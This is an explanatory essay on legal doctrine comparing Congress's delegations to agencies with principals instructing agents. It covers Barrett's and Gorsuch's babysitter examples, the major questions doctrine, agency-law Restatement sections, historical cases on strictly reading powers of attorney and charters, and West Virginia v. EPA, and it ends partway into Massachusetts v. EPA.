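# Does Congress delegating to agencies resemble a principal instructing an agent?

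## What the comparison claims and what agency law assumes

The US Congress writes federal statutes and leaves most of their implementation to the President, Cabinet secretaries and agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When a statute grants power to make binding decisions, lawyers call the grant a delegation. Many delegations state a goal broadly and leave the means open, so courts often have to decide how much power they grant. Some judges and scholars defend narrow readings by comparing Congress to a person who sends somebody on an errand, and they argue that people on errands should not stretch their instructions.

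Justice Amy Coney Barrett made the comparison with two examples in her 2023 concurring opinion (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) in the Supreme Court case *Biden v. Nebraska*. In the first, a grocer tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy apples for the store, without saying how many. Barrett argued that if the grocer usually keeps 200 apples on hand, the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because a grocer who wanted such an unusual purchase would have said so more directly. In the second, a parent leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought ice cream or a film would have been fine, and that the trip might fit the instruction literally, but she doubted very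 much that it fitted any reasonable understanding of it.

The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student-aid rules in a national emergency. In August 2022, the Secretary relied on it to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers and up to $20,000 for those who had received Pell Grants. The plan covered about 43 million people and about $430 billion in debt, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Agency 3d*. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not give him this power.

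The apple example corresponds to the Act's history. Before 2022, Secretaries had used the Act only once on a rule about debt cancellation, in 2003, to excuse borrowers from a requirement that their years of public service be uninterrupted. Compared with that record, canceling $430 billion looks like buying the thousand apples. The point of the babysitter example is that the larger the step, the more a listener expects the person in charge to have mentioned it.

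Barrett accepted that any of several facts could make the trip a fair reading of the same six words, even without express permission. The parent might have left amusement-park tickets on the counter, pointed out the suitcases, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandmother.

### The major questions doctrine

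Barrett told the stories to defend the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's demand for clear congressional authorization when the executive claims an extraordinary power under a statute. Wording that could bear the claimed meaning is not enough. The justices consider the money and political controversy at stake, whether officials have discovered a new power in an old statute, whether an agency has strayed from its usual field, and whether the claim depends on an obscure or very general phrase. On such grounds, the Court refused to let the EPA use the words "best system of emission reduction" to move the country's power generation away from coal in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It based the doctrine there on both the separation of powers and "a practical understanding of legislative intent", and the justices have not agreed on how the two fit together. In *Learning Resources, Inc.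 v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a 1977 emergency statute does not let the President impose tariffs, but only three of them joined the part of the opinion that applied the doctrine, as noted in a post on the blog Notice & Comment. The other three found ordinary interpretation sufficient. The dissenters accepted the doctrine but thought the President had satisfied it. A month later, in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) judged the doctrine's future "far from settled".

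The doctrine was particularly difficult for Barrett because she is a textualist, who reads a statute for the meaning its words would have to a reasonable reader in context. Justice Elena Kagan had charged that textualists reach for the doctrine when they dislike the answer the text gives them. Barrett took the charge seriously. A clear-statement rule forbids a court to read a text as having a certain effect unless the text is explicit about it. If the doctrine were such a rule, she conceded, judges would sometimes have to pass over the better reading of a statute for a weaker one to protect a value outside the statute. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar John Manning, she said such rules put a "clarity tax" on Congress. With the babysitter example, she could answer that if an ordinary listener already hears a limit in "make sure the kids have fun", a judge who hears a similar limit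 in a statute is only reading it well.

Whether ordinary listeners do hear it is a question of fact. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, call the doctrine "a canon in search of legitimization" and count Barrett's appeal to ordinary understanding among the attempts to legitimize it. Baumann, an appellate lawyer, found two claims in her argument in *Let's talk about that Barrett concurrence (on the "contextual major questions doctrine")*, written just after the decision. The first is that Congress does not authorize large things in vague words. Baumann thought this was false and offered the whole field of immigration law as a counterexample. The second is about how principals talk to those who act for them, and he objected that nobody had tested it.

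He added a harder point, which he credited to the legal scholar Ryan Doerfler. If high stakes call for caution before acting on an uncertain reading, courts should be cautious too, since striking down a vaccination rule in a pandemic is also momentous. The legal scholar Ilan Wurman had already argued that agencies owe their existence to statutes and so bear the burden of showing their authority. That may be right, but it is a premise about government, and it can't be derived from examples like Barrett's babysitter, which include a principal and an agent but no one in the position of the judge.

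### Authority in agency law

Barrett introduced both stories with agency law, the private law of principals and agents, and quoted its standard summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes the Restatements to organize judge-made law. Courts often cite them, although they are not binding.

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent for another person, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The relation is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the task. Every element is required, so a neighbour who mows somebody's lawn unasked is not an agent.

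Actual authority determines what an agent may do. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent actually and reasonably believes from the principal's words and conduct that the principal wants the act done.

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's free textbook *Agency* (2025) reprints with examples, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and to take acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver with a package to take across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. An agent whom a collector engages to buy first editions may sign a purchase contract, but not one that waives the collector's right to a trial over the seller's bullying of him in junior high school. Comment e, the Institute's explanatory note on which Barrett relied, lists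 the kinds of context, such as the 200 apples, that count in judging an agent's understanding: earlier dealings between the two, the customs of the trade, and the nature of the principal's business or personal situation.

Barrett's quotation from section 2.02 uses an ellipsis in place of the Restatement's words about necessary and incidental acts, which enlarge an agent's authority. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that a federal appeals court cited comment d, which covers those words, in a dispute over whether terms printed on packages of shingles bound the homeowners whose roofers had opened them. The omission does not weaken Barrett's two stories, because buying eight hundred surplus apples is not incidental to stocking a shop, and children can have fun without a hotel. But a statute often sets an objective that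 can be reached only by taking large steps, and in those cases the missing words would help the agency. Under agency law, an agent must respect the limits a principal would expect and also do what the job requires. As a whole, that law supports narrow readings less consistently than the stories do.

### Two meanings of "principal" and "agent"

Economists and political scientists use "principal" and "agent" in a different sense. Their principal-agent theory is about what happens when one party depends on another who knows more about the task and wants something different, as shareholders depend on managers and voters on politicians. The relationship need not involve consent, instruction or a duty of loyalty. The theory assumes that agents will serve themselves where they can, and researchers use it to study what pay, monitoring or rules would bring agents' conduct closer to what the principal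 wants.

An agency lawyer would ask what a reasonable babysitter would have understood the parent's words to mean. An economist would ask whether a sitter who would enjoy a free weekend of rollercoasters will take advantage of vague words, and what the parent might do about it beforehand. A parent with that worry could sensibly require written permission for overnight trips, and could keep to that rule even when the fairest reading of her instruction allowed a trip. Incentives can therefore justify a stricter rule than meaning can, and a writer who moves from one to the other without saying so may defend the strict rule with an argument that supports only the milder one.

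Justice Neil Gorsuch makes this shift in his concurring opinion in *Learning Resources*. He begins with nineteenth-century legal decisions on powers of attorney and similar instruments, and concludes that for legislative power "Congress is the principal and executive officials are the agents." Soon afterwards he explains that courts read delegated powers strictly because those who hold them could be tempted to exploit loose language for their own benefit. He adds that members of the executive branch have "strong incentives" to exploit any doubt in an old statute. He may well be right about officials, but this premise is about their conduct, and it would hold even if Congress had meant every broad word it wrote.

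### Gorsuch and Barrett on the babysitter

Gorsuch and Barrett agree that the babysitter went too far but disagree about why. Gorsuch argues that the word "fun" favors the sitter, because children do have fun on rollercoasters and in hotels. If she still loses, the reason must be something other than language. He identifies it as a norm that a person exercising someone else's authority needs a clear statement before doing anything extraordinary with it.

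Gorsuch illustrates the norm by keeping the instruction the same and changing the relationship. If one parent left the children with the other parent and said the same words, the trip to the amusement park might be perfectly all right, though "fun" would mean what it did before. If the babysitter were instead on a kibbutz, or in some other community that raises its children collectively, he writes that it is "hardly obvious" she would be overstepping. He takes the two cases to show that the limit comes from what a society believes about parents and sitters. He argues that the same holds for statutes, where the belief comes from Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress.

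Barrett had already used the example of the other parent in *Biden v. Nebraska*, to show that the balance of power between two people shapes what each understands the other to mean. She and Gorsuch both accept the example and agree on how it comes out, but she treats the relationship as part of the context that gives the words their meaning, while he treats it as an outside rule that "loads the dice".

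Barrett answered Gorsuch in her own concurrence in 2026. She wrote that he had attacked "a straw man", because she had never held that common sense alone explains the major questions cases. The context she relied on, she said, had always included legal conventions and the structure of the Constitution. Her 2023 opinion supports this, since it invokes Article I within about a page of the babysitter example. Gorsuch's reading had some basis too, because the same opinion derives the doctrine from "commonsense principles of communication". In 2026 he also repeated Baumann's complaint that she had produced no evidence of what people expect when Congress delegates. Barrett noted his turn to incentives and asked what business judges have making it harder for Congress to give a power away if the Constitution allows it.

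Agency law favours Barrett's description but does not decide between the two. Under section 2.02, a reasonable agent interprets instructions in light of the circumstances and the fiduciary duty to the principal, so the norm about delegated power is already part of the interpretation. Gorsuch's variations prove that relationships affect meaning, which Barrett had never denied, but not that a judge must sometimes prefer the worse reading. The two justices would disagree about a babysitter who had been shown the suitcases and told about the $2,000 but had no explicit permission to travel. Barrett would accept those clues as enough, whereas Gorsuch, as she understands him, would want Congress to have spoken precisely.

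Neither Barrett nor Gorsuch adopts the whole private rule, however. Under Section 2.02, an agent's interpretation is reasonable if it matches a meaning that the agent knows the principal attached to the words. The reasonable-person standard applies only if the agent knows of no such meaning. A babysitter who knows that this family uses "fun" to mean rollercoasters may therefore take the children to ride them. Barrett instead looks for objectified intent, the intent a reasonable reader would gather from a law's text and legal setting, whatever any legislator had in mind. Gorsuch is equally wary of intentions that Congress never enacted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson comes closer to the agency-law rule because she would consult the committee reports behind the tariff statute.

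### Five questions for the comparison

Both justices assume that a parent and a legislature are enough alike that we can learn about one from the other. The errand stories depend on several facts that may be absent from a real delegation. Five questions help identify these facts, and the same questions apply to private agents and AI agents as well as to statutes.

The grocer and the parent each give their own instructions, so it makes sense to ask what they wanted. The Restatement also allows for co-principals, two or more persons who jointly appoint one agent for the same matter, so an agency relation can exist even when an instruction has more than one author. But a second author complicates the test of actual authority. If one parent meant rollercoasters and the other meant ice cream, nobody can say "what the principal wants" without a rule for combining the two. Objectified intent is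 one such rule, and interpreters who apply it stop looking for what anyone wanted.

An instruction may be broad by oversight or by choice. The parent at the door is in a hurry and has never thought about amusement parks. Another parent might use the same words after thinking hard about the weekend, realizing that she cannot foresee the weather or the children's moods, and deciding to leave the choice to the sitter. A reader who limits those words to ordinary cases follows the hurried parent's wishes but frustrates the careful parent's. Kagan defends broad delegation on the ground that Congress often resembles the careful parent.

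An agent must act loyally for the principal and, under section 8.09, comply with the principal's lawful instructions. The babysitter has no other employer whose orders might conflict with the parent's. An agent who also answers to someone else may fill in the details of a broad instruction on that other person's behalf, a risk absent from the stories.

Whether an agent should act on a doubtful reading depends partly on how easily it can consult the principal. The hotel seems outrageous largely because the sitter could have phoned the parent. When asking takes a minute, going ahead on a doubtful reading is hard to excuse, and a narrow default does little damage because the parent can always say yes. If an answer would take years, a narrow default may keep the children indoors that whole time. The delay gives the agent more reason to act on a best guess, but it also leaves a wrong guess uncorrected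 for longer.

A private principal can nearly always take back the power it gave an agent. Under section 3.10, revocation takes effect as soon as the agent has notice of it, even if the principal had promised not to revoke. There are exceptions, such as powers that secure a debt. A grocer whose clerk has bought a thousand apples has lost some money but can send a different clerk tomorrow. Gorsuch himself points out that Congress has more difficulty reclaiming power, because a President can veto the bill that would do so.

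## Powers of attorney and charters in the old private-law cases

Barrett's babysitter is hypothetical, but English and American courts have decided many real disputes over people who claimed broad powers on someone else's authority. Gorsuch relies on eight of these cases, decided between 1765 and 1870, in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's tariff decision. He argues that the major questions doctrine continues an old rule under which anyone who claimed an extraordinary delegated power had to show clear words granting it. In four of the cases, a private principal had appointed an agent. Most of the others are closer to a dispute about the EPA, because they involved a company or town that got its rule-making power from a legislature.

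### Strict reading of powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a formal document in which a principal authorizes an agent to act in the principal's name. The one in *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827) was very broad. The agent could act "generally for him and in his name" and do whatever was "requisite, expedient, and advisable" in the principal's affairs, just as the principal could have done in person. But when the agent accepted certain debts on the principal's behalf, the English court held that he had no authority to do so, because powers of attorney were "instruments to be construed strictly" and this one contained "no express power" to accept debts.

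The court wanted more specific language, however many general words the document contained. The general words do seem to cover what the agent did, since people take on debts in the course of their affairs.

In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine had borrowed money on his principal's credit to keep the mine running. The court described his appointment as one to carry on the affairs of the mine "in the usual manner". The judges found no proof that the principal had expressly authorized borrowing from bankers, or that such borrowing was "necessary in the ordinary course of the undertaking". They held that the manager lacked the authority even though he had borrowed to deal with an "emergency suddenly arising". This reasoning is less strict than that of *Attwood* because it depends on how people usually run mines. A lender who could prove that mine managers ordinarily borrowed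 might have won.

In *Palmer v. Hatch* (1870), a Missouri court held that an agent with power to sell casks of whiskey could not also warrant them against future seizure. The court called the power to give such a warranty "unusual and extraordinary" and required "express authority" for it.

In *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Joshua Robe (2026), a law student at Notre Dame, traces the rule behind these decisions through the treatises of the period. He relies mainly on Justice Joseph Story, who explained in his 1839 book on agency law that courts ordinarily read formal instruments strictly. An agent had only the authority "given in terms" and whatever was "necessary and proper" for carrying it out. The first two Restatements reasoned that people draft formal documents with care, so a court may presume that the document contains everything the principal intended.

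The strict rule does not fit the babysitter, because a parent on the way out of the door does not draft instructions with care. Gorsuch's private-law authorities mostly concern formal instruments or commercial appointments, and a statute is much more like a power of attorney than like the parent's six words. But the presumption of careful drafting can also help the agent, because a principal who chose every word carefully presumably chose the broad ones carefully too.

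Courts were stricter still about powers that could ruin the principal. The earliest example Robe found is an 1815 Massachusetts case about an agent with express power to buy and sell goods. The court refused to infer that subagents (people an agent appoints to do part of the work) could sign promissory notes, which are written promises to pay. It said that such a power "may be dangerous" and would be hard to confine to deals that benefited the company. In 1887, New York's highest court would infer a power to make notes only if it was "practically indispensable" to the agent's duties. The Privy Council's *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant, Limited v. Quebec Bank* (1893), a Canadian appeal heard in London, appears in the law reports under the heading "Power to Borrow must be express".

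Private law comes closest to the major questions doctrine in its treatment of dangerous powers. A power that would normally be implied as a necessary means to the agent's task needs an express grant if it could do enough harm. Robe can firmly place only three powers in this class: borrowing, giving away the principal's property, and confessing judgment (conceding a lawsuit on the principal's behalf). He accepts that the extent of the class is debatable. All three put the principal's own money at risk. Canceling $430 billion of student debt fits this pattern well, since the United States was the lender. A regulation that makes power companies close coal plants may be just as expensive, but the companies and their customers bear the cost, and Congress loses no property. To require an express grant there, a court would have to treat the loss of legislative power, or harm to the public, as equivalent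 to a private principal's debts.

### Companies and towns with power to make rules

The Company of Cutlers regulated cutlery makers under an Act of Parliament that gave it broad authority over its members. It adopted a bylaw that let its officials search members' workshops and warehouses for "deceitful and unworkmanly" goods. The officials seized some forks, and the owner sued. In *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786), the Court of King's Bench held both the bylaw and the seizure unlawful. Lord Mansfield, the presiding judge, called a power to make bylaws that forfeit people's property an "extraordinary power", beyond those that a corporation has by default. He said the Company could have this power only if Parliament had "expressly given" it.

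A New York court borrowed this reasoning in 1837, when the Long Island Railroad Company declared 2,700 of its shares forfeited. Everyone agreed that the company had broad power to regulate its shares, but the court described *Kirk* in detail and held that the company could forfeit shares only if its charter expressly said so. A charter is the document in which a legislature or monarch creates a corporation and lists its powers.

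*Ex parte Burnett* (1857) is the most useful of these cases for the modern debate. The town of Cahaba, Alabama, set the price of a liquor licence at $1,000, fined James Burnett for not having one, and imprisoned him when he did not pay. Burnett asked a court to release him because the town had exceeded its charter. The charter let the town make the rules it thought "requisite and necessary" for its "security, welfare, and convenience" and for preserving health and good order. It also specifically gave the town the privilege of licensing liquor sales. The court still ruled for Burnett. It reasoned that a $1,000 fee amounted to a ban on selling liquor, and that the charter did not expressly grant a power to prohibit.

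Cahaba had a better textual argument than the mine manager because its charter named the subject it had acted on. The judges considered the measure's effect rather than its form. The Supreme Court did much the same in *West Virginia v. EPA*, while acknowledging that closing coal plants would reduce emissions.

By the late nineteenth century, American lawyers knew the municipal version of the rule as Dillon's Rule, after the judge and treatise writer John Dillon. A town could exercise the powers that the state had granted in express words, those "necessarily or fairly implied in or incident to" them, and those indispensable to the town's declared purposes. Courts resolved any reasonable doubt against the town. Robe sets Dillon's sentence beside Story's sentence about agents and argues that the public rule came from the private one. The two sentences are very close in substance, and courts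 described towns as agents of the state, but parallel wording cannot prove where a rule came from. Robe also argues that even if Dillon's Rule arose separately, it shows nineteenth-century courts requiring clearer words from legislatures for more important powers.

### Natelson's account of incidental authority

The constitutional scholar Rob Natelson explains in *Justice Gorsuch's Take on the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that eighteenth-century courts balanced strict reading of grants with a doctrine of incidental authority, because strict reading could defeat what the parties wanted. Under this doctrine, an express power could include powers the grant did not mention. Parties could exclude these incidental powers, or make certain they were included by adding phrases such as "necessary and proper", which the drafters of the Constitution later used for Congress.

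Under Natelson's test, an unmentioned power had to be less important than the express one, or "less worthy" in the language of the time. It also had to be either a customary way of using the express power or reasonably necessary to its use.

His main illustration is a steward whom a landowner appoints to manage an estate. The steward may lease individual plots for short terms even if the appointment does not mention leases, because each lease matters less than the management of the whole estate and stewards customarily manage land by leasing it. The steward may not sell the estate, because a sale is at least as important as management and nobody needs to sell land in order to manage it. Even a less important power is not implied unless it is customary or necessary. For example, someone who receives a mine from a landowner may cross the landowner's remaining property to reach it only if miners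 customarily do so or the work requires it.

The same test explains two of the decisions Gorsuch cites. In *Hawtayne*, the court found that borrowing was neither usual nor necessary in the ordinary running of a mine. In *Burnett*, as Natelson reads it, the town tried to derive a greater power to prohibit from a lesser power to regulate.

Natelson concludes that the major questions doctrine and the doctrine of incidental authority are "logically the same". He argues that a power is extraordinary if it is as important as the express powers, or if it is neither customary nor necessary for using them. Such a power cannot be incidental, so an agency has it only if Congress granted it expressly.

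The law of incidental authority and the major questions doctrine also treat the size of a power differently. Under Natelson's test, a court compares the claimed power with the express power it accompanies, so a very large express power can have large incidents. His example is *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall held that Congress could charter a national bank although the Constitution mentions no such power. Marshall thought a bank less important than the "great powers" it would serve, such as taxing and borrowing, and the law of incidental authority required only that. By the measures the Supreme Court uses now, a national bank was plainly a major question, so under the major questions doctrine its size would be a reason to doubt that Congress had the power to charter it.

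A second difference arises when the parties disagree about what the express words cover. The EPA defended its power-plant rule as a "system of emission reduction", as the statute required, rather than as an incident of some other power. Of the two halves of the old law, incidental authority and strict construction, only strict construction bears on such a dispute. In the tariff case, for example, Natelson agrees with Gorsuch about the rule but thinks the Court got the result wrong. In his view, the Founders classed tariffs that served both regulation and revenue as regulations of commerce, so the power to "regulate" imports clearly included them.

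### How far back the rule goes

The age of the rule matters because critics accuse the Court of inventing the doctrine recently. Many scholars trace it back no further than a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. The accusation is awkward for originalist judges, who read the Constitution as people understood it when the states ratified it. If courts in 1788 already required clear words to grant extraordinary powers, the Court can claim to be restoring an old practice.

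Natelson accepts that the doctrine is old but doubts that Gorsuch's cases carry it back to the Founding. Six of the eight date from the nineteenth century, decades after ratification, and the two earlier ones give only weak support. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), Lord Camden held that a British Secretary of State had no power to issue a warrant to seize an author's papers, and said that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive". But Camden was looking for that power in the common law, not interpreting a statute. *Kirk* did involve an Act of Parliament, but Natelson objects that corporations at the time had no incidental authority at all, because courts read a sovereign's grants in the sovereign's favour. If so, the cutlers would have lost even if the unmentioned power had been trivial, so the case shows little about important ones. That objection may go too far, since Mansfield,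 in Gorsuch's account, contrasted forfeiture with powers that corporations did have by default.

Robe, who submitted his article before Gorsuch's opinion appeared, supplies some of the missing evidence. A lawyers' handbook printed in Dublin in 1772 reported that authorities of this kind "receive a very strict interpretation", and a 1780 digest of English law advised that an authority "ought to be strictly pursued". So lawyers of the Founding generation knew the private rule. There is less evidence that courts then applied it to public bodies. Robe's main sources for towns begin in 1827. For administrative bodies, he quotes treatises of 1891 and 1905 and acknowledges that someone would need to look for earlier examples.

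### From private instruments to statutes

In *Attwood*, *Hawtayne* and *Palmer*, the practical question was whether a principal was bound to an outsider. The outsiders were the holder of an accepted debt, a bank and a buyer of whiskey. Each had chosen to deal with an agent and wanted that agent's authority to be wide. When the court read the authority narrowly, the outsider bore the loss. That is often fair, because a bank, for example, can ask to see the power of attorney or write to the principal before it lends.

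Unlike the bank, a company that challenges a regulation never chose to deal with the agency, and it wants the agency's authority to be narrow. The fairness argument for strict reading in the bank's case, that the outsider could have checked first, therefore does not apply. There may be another argument for strict reading, since people whom the government can fine or imprison have a strong claim to clear notice of the power used against them. But strict reading would then protect the public from the agent, rather than protecting the principal as it did in private law.

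Gorsuch describes the old courts as "pro-principal" and the major questions doctrine as "pro-Congress". In the private suits, strict reading spared principals from debts they were unwilling to pay. But Congress is not normally a party when a company challenges a regulation. It may have wanted the agency to do exactly what the company opposes, in which case a narrow reading frustrates the principal it is meant to protect.

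*Kirk* and *Burnett* are better precedents in this respect. The fork owner and the liquor seller were both resisting a rule-maker, and the legislature that had granted the power was absent. Both cases also show courts applying a strict rule to instructions with many authors, since Parliament and the Alabama legislature were assemblies. But courts had a special reason to read charters narrowly, because they favoured the sovereign over the body that received the grant. The Company of Cutlers was an association of tradesmen with its own interests. When Congress grants power to the President or the EPA, both sides belong to the same government, so a court cannot use a rule that favours the sovereign to choose between them.

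The old law was also less uniform about emergencies than *Hawtayne* suggests. The traditional counterexample is a ship's master, who could borrow on the owners' credit for urgent repairs in a distant port when he could not consult them. Lawyers usually cite section 47 of the second Restatement of Agency, published in 1958, for a broader principle covering agents who face an unforeseen crisis and cannot practicably reach the principal. These rules widen an agent's authority in the conditions that agencies often cite to justify their actions. They depend on how hard it is to consult the principal, which explains why a master abroad might have a power that a mine manager lacked.

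Congress falls somewhere between the two kinds of principal, because an agency can always reach it but may not get an answer before the harm is done. The rule for ship's masters therefore gives some support to temporary measures that prevent a loss while Congress considers the matter. It gives much less support to a permanent programme, because the master's power was to save the voyage the owners had ordered, and a storm did not entitle him to enter a different trade. The rule also does not settle how to read a statute in which Congress has itself provided for emergencies, since the private rule fills a gap that the principal left. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs refused to make any exception for emergency statutes. A lawyer applying the private law of agency would first have asked how quickly Congress could have acted.

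Barrett responded to Gorsuch's historical argument in the same Supreme Court decision. She wrote that the state cases and the old corporate law support a "background legal convention" that informs the most natural meaning of a statute, but do not show that the Supreme Court, whose powers come from Article III of the Constitution, has ever adopted a true clear-statement rule. Gorsuch had also cited federal cases about early railroad commissions, which she read as attempts to find out what a legislature had meant. In 1897, for example, the Court concluded that Congress "did not intend" to let the Interstate Commerce Commission set railroad rates.

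Good evidence that a speaker meant something else overrides a convention about how people speak, but not a clear-statement rule. Natelson's history gives Barrett some support, because courts developed incidental authority to carry out what the parties intended. *Attwood* is harder for her to explain, because the principal had used nearly every general phrase available and the court still required an express power, as judges do when they apply a rule. Robe thinks the evidence at least supports Barrett's kind of convention and may support a binding rule for statutes. On private law alone, Gorsuch has the better argument about powers of attorney. But Barrett is right that a rule for such documents does not bind the Supreme Court when it reads an Act of Congress, and that Gorsuch needs a further reason to apply it to statutes.

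### Congress as an agent of the people

One possible reason is that the Constitution is a kind of power of attorney. Legal scholars Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman argue in a 2017 book, which Gorsuch cites, that the Constitution is best understood as "some kind of agency or fiduciary instrument". In their view, the people are the principal and Congress is one of their agents, so Congress appoints a subagent when it gives power to an executive official. James Madison used similar language in 1788, when he called the federal and state governments "different agents and trustees of the people".

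Other scholars, including Samuel Bray and Paul Miller, have objected that such language was rhetoric and created no legal duties. Robe replies with the Supreme Court's 1928 decision in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*, which traced the limits on Congress's power to delegate to a rule of agency law. The decision is good evidence that judges have used agency law in constitutional cases. It does not show that they adopted every rule about private agents, and the Court noted in the same passage that the rule had been applied more widely to constitutions than in private law. Robe also argues that the name "administrative agency" confirms the connection, but this is weak evidence.

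If Lawson and Seidman are right, Congress does not belong at the top of the errand stories, because it is a principal only in relation to the executive and is itself the people's agent. Natelson infers from this that Congress may delegate a power only as far as the people allowed. He counts more than thirty separate powers that the Constitution gives to Congress, and thinks interpreters must work out how much of each one Congress may delegate.

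On this view, Congress's intent matters less than it does to Barrett or Gorsuch. A steward who may lease plots but not sell the estate cannot authorize an assistant to sell it, however clearly he writes the instruction. A clear enough grant is sufficient under the major questions doctrine, but by the steward reasoning, a clear statement from Congress could not validate a delegation that the people never permitted. Natelson accepts this result for the tariff statute. He thinks Congress did give the President the power to impose tariffs, and that the Court should have struck down the grant as unconstitutional instead of disputing its meaning.

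The subagent view also limits Congress itself. Natelson argues that manufacturing, agriculture, crime and land use are at least as important as the commerce that the Constitution lets Congress regulate, so power over them cannot be an incident of the commerce power. He calls the Supreme Court's current law, which treats it as one, "very far-fetched". Much of modern federal regulation depends on that law, so a judge who adopted Natelson's whole theory would have to deny Congress many of the powers that Gorsuch's "pro-Congress" doctrine is supposed to preserve for it.

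## The Clean Air Act and breadth chosen on purpose

Courts that read a power of attorney strictly could usually assume that the principal had never wanted the debt or warranty in dispute. That assumption is harder to make about the Clean Air Act, because Congress gave the EPA much of its power in very general terms when it enacted the modern Act in 1970. If legislators chose those terms because they could not foresee what the agency would need to do, a court that narrows them departs from Congress's instruction. The Supreme Court accepted this argument about one part of the Act in 2007, but in 2022 it refused to read another part as broadly as the EPA did.

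### How section 111 works

Chief Justice John Roberts described the Act's three main programmes for stationary sources of pollution, such as factories and power plants, in the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Under the first, the EPA decides how much of a common pollutant the air may safely contain, and the states decide which sources must cut back. Under the second, which covers toxic substances, the EPA requires major sources to make the greatest reduction it considers achievable. The third is section 111.

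To set a limit under section 111, the EPA first determines the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated" for a category of source, taking account of cost, energy needs, and health and environmental effects unrelated to air quality. It then calculates how far emissions would fall if sources used that system, and sets a limit that matches this reduction. Operators may generally meet the limit in any way they like, so plants need not install the "best system" itself.

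In 1976, for example, the EPA decided that the best system for sulfuric acid factories was a fibre device that catches acid mist, and it based the limit on what the device could achieve. In 1996 it chose a flare that burns off the gases from municipal landfills. It made both rules under section 111(d), a subsection for existing sources whose pollution the other two programmes do not cover. Under this subsection, the EPA decides how much sources must cut their pollution, and the states write the enforceable rules. By 2015, the agency had used it for only four pollutants from five kinds of source. In 1987, a senator who later helped shape the 1990 amendments called it an "obscure, never-used section of the law".

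Carbon dioxide fell into this gap because the EPA had neither set an air-quality standard for it nor listed it as hazardous. In 2015, the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule for existing coal and gas plants. The agency found that coal plants could burn their fuel more efficiently, but that this would reduce emissions only slightly. It therefore decided that the "best system" also included shifting electricity generation from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar. An operator could comply by running a plant less, building or investing in cleaner generation, or buying credits from others who had cut their emissions.

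The EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. No existing coal plant could have met the limits without shifting generation in one of these ways. The limits were also stricter than those the EPA set for new plants on the same day. The rule never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the EPA repealed it in 2019.

### The opposed readings in *West Virginia v. EPA*

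The Obama and Biden administrations, many power companies and environmental groups argued that the EPA could choose generation shifting as the "best system" because it was a cheap and established way to cut emissions. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the challengers argued that section 111(d) allows only limits that apply to individual power plants.

There are good textual arguments for both a broad and a narrow reading. "System" is a broad word, and it describes an electricity grid well, since extra power from one generator immediately reduces what others need to produce. Congress also amended section 111 in 1977 to require the best "technological" system for new sources, then removed the adjective in 1990, so it had evidently considered how broad the phrase should be. The narrow reading rests on the requirement that the limit be achievable "through the application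 of" the system. The EPA reasoned in 2019 that one applies a system to a particular building or installation, and running a coal plant for fewer hours does not make it burn coal more cleanly.

The six justices in the majority did not fully adopt either reading. Roberts wrote that the word "system", "shorn of all context", is "an empty vessel", and that such a vague grant was not close to the clear authorization the major questions doctrine requires. He did not decide whether the phrase covers only measures at individual plants.

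Roberts relied heavily on the EPA's past practice. Under section 111, the agency had always based its limits on controls that made a source run more cleanly. Even in a 2005 mercury rule that let plants trade allowances, it based the overall cap on what scrubbers (devices that wash pollutants out of exhaust gas) could achieve. Roberts also noted that Congress had repeatedly refused to enact a carbon trading scheme, and that the EPA had admitted that electricity transmission and storage were outside its traditional expertise.

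This record resembles the 200 apples in Barrett's story of the grocer, but past practice is informative only if the agent had a reason to act differently. The EPA set no carbon dioxide limits for power plants before 2015, so its earlier failure to shift generation for that purpose proves little. The mercury rule is better evidence because shifting generation away from coal would have reduced mercury too, yet the EPA still based the cap on equipment.

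Roberts is most persuasive on how the EPA arrived at its numbers. Engineers can measure what a filter achieves, but if the best system is generation shifting, the EPA can require a little or a lot, and it chose an amount it considered "reasonable." The government replied that the agency could not require a shift that was exorbitantly expensive or that threatened the grid's reliability. To Roberts, this only showed how much national energy policy the EPA would be making.

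Justice Elena Kagan answered in her dissent that every rule for power plants affects the energy mix, because even requiring a filter makes coal power more expensive. Roberts distinguished between a rule that reduces coal's market share as a side effect and one in which the agency decides how large that share should be. That difference is real, but Congress had told the EPA to consider both cost and energy requirements, so it must have expected the agency to make some judgments about energy.

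### *Massachusetts v. EPA* and obsolescence

Fifteen years earlier, the EPA itself argued for a narrow reading. In 2003, it refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it said the Act gave it no power to address climate change. Massachusetts and others sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency.

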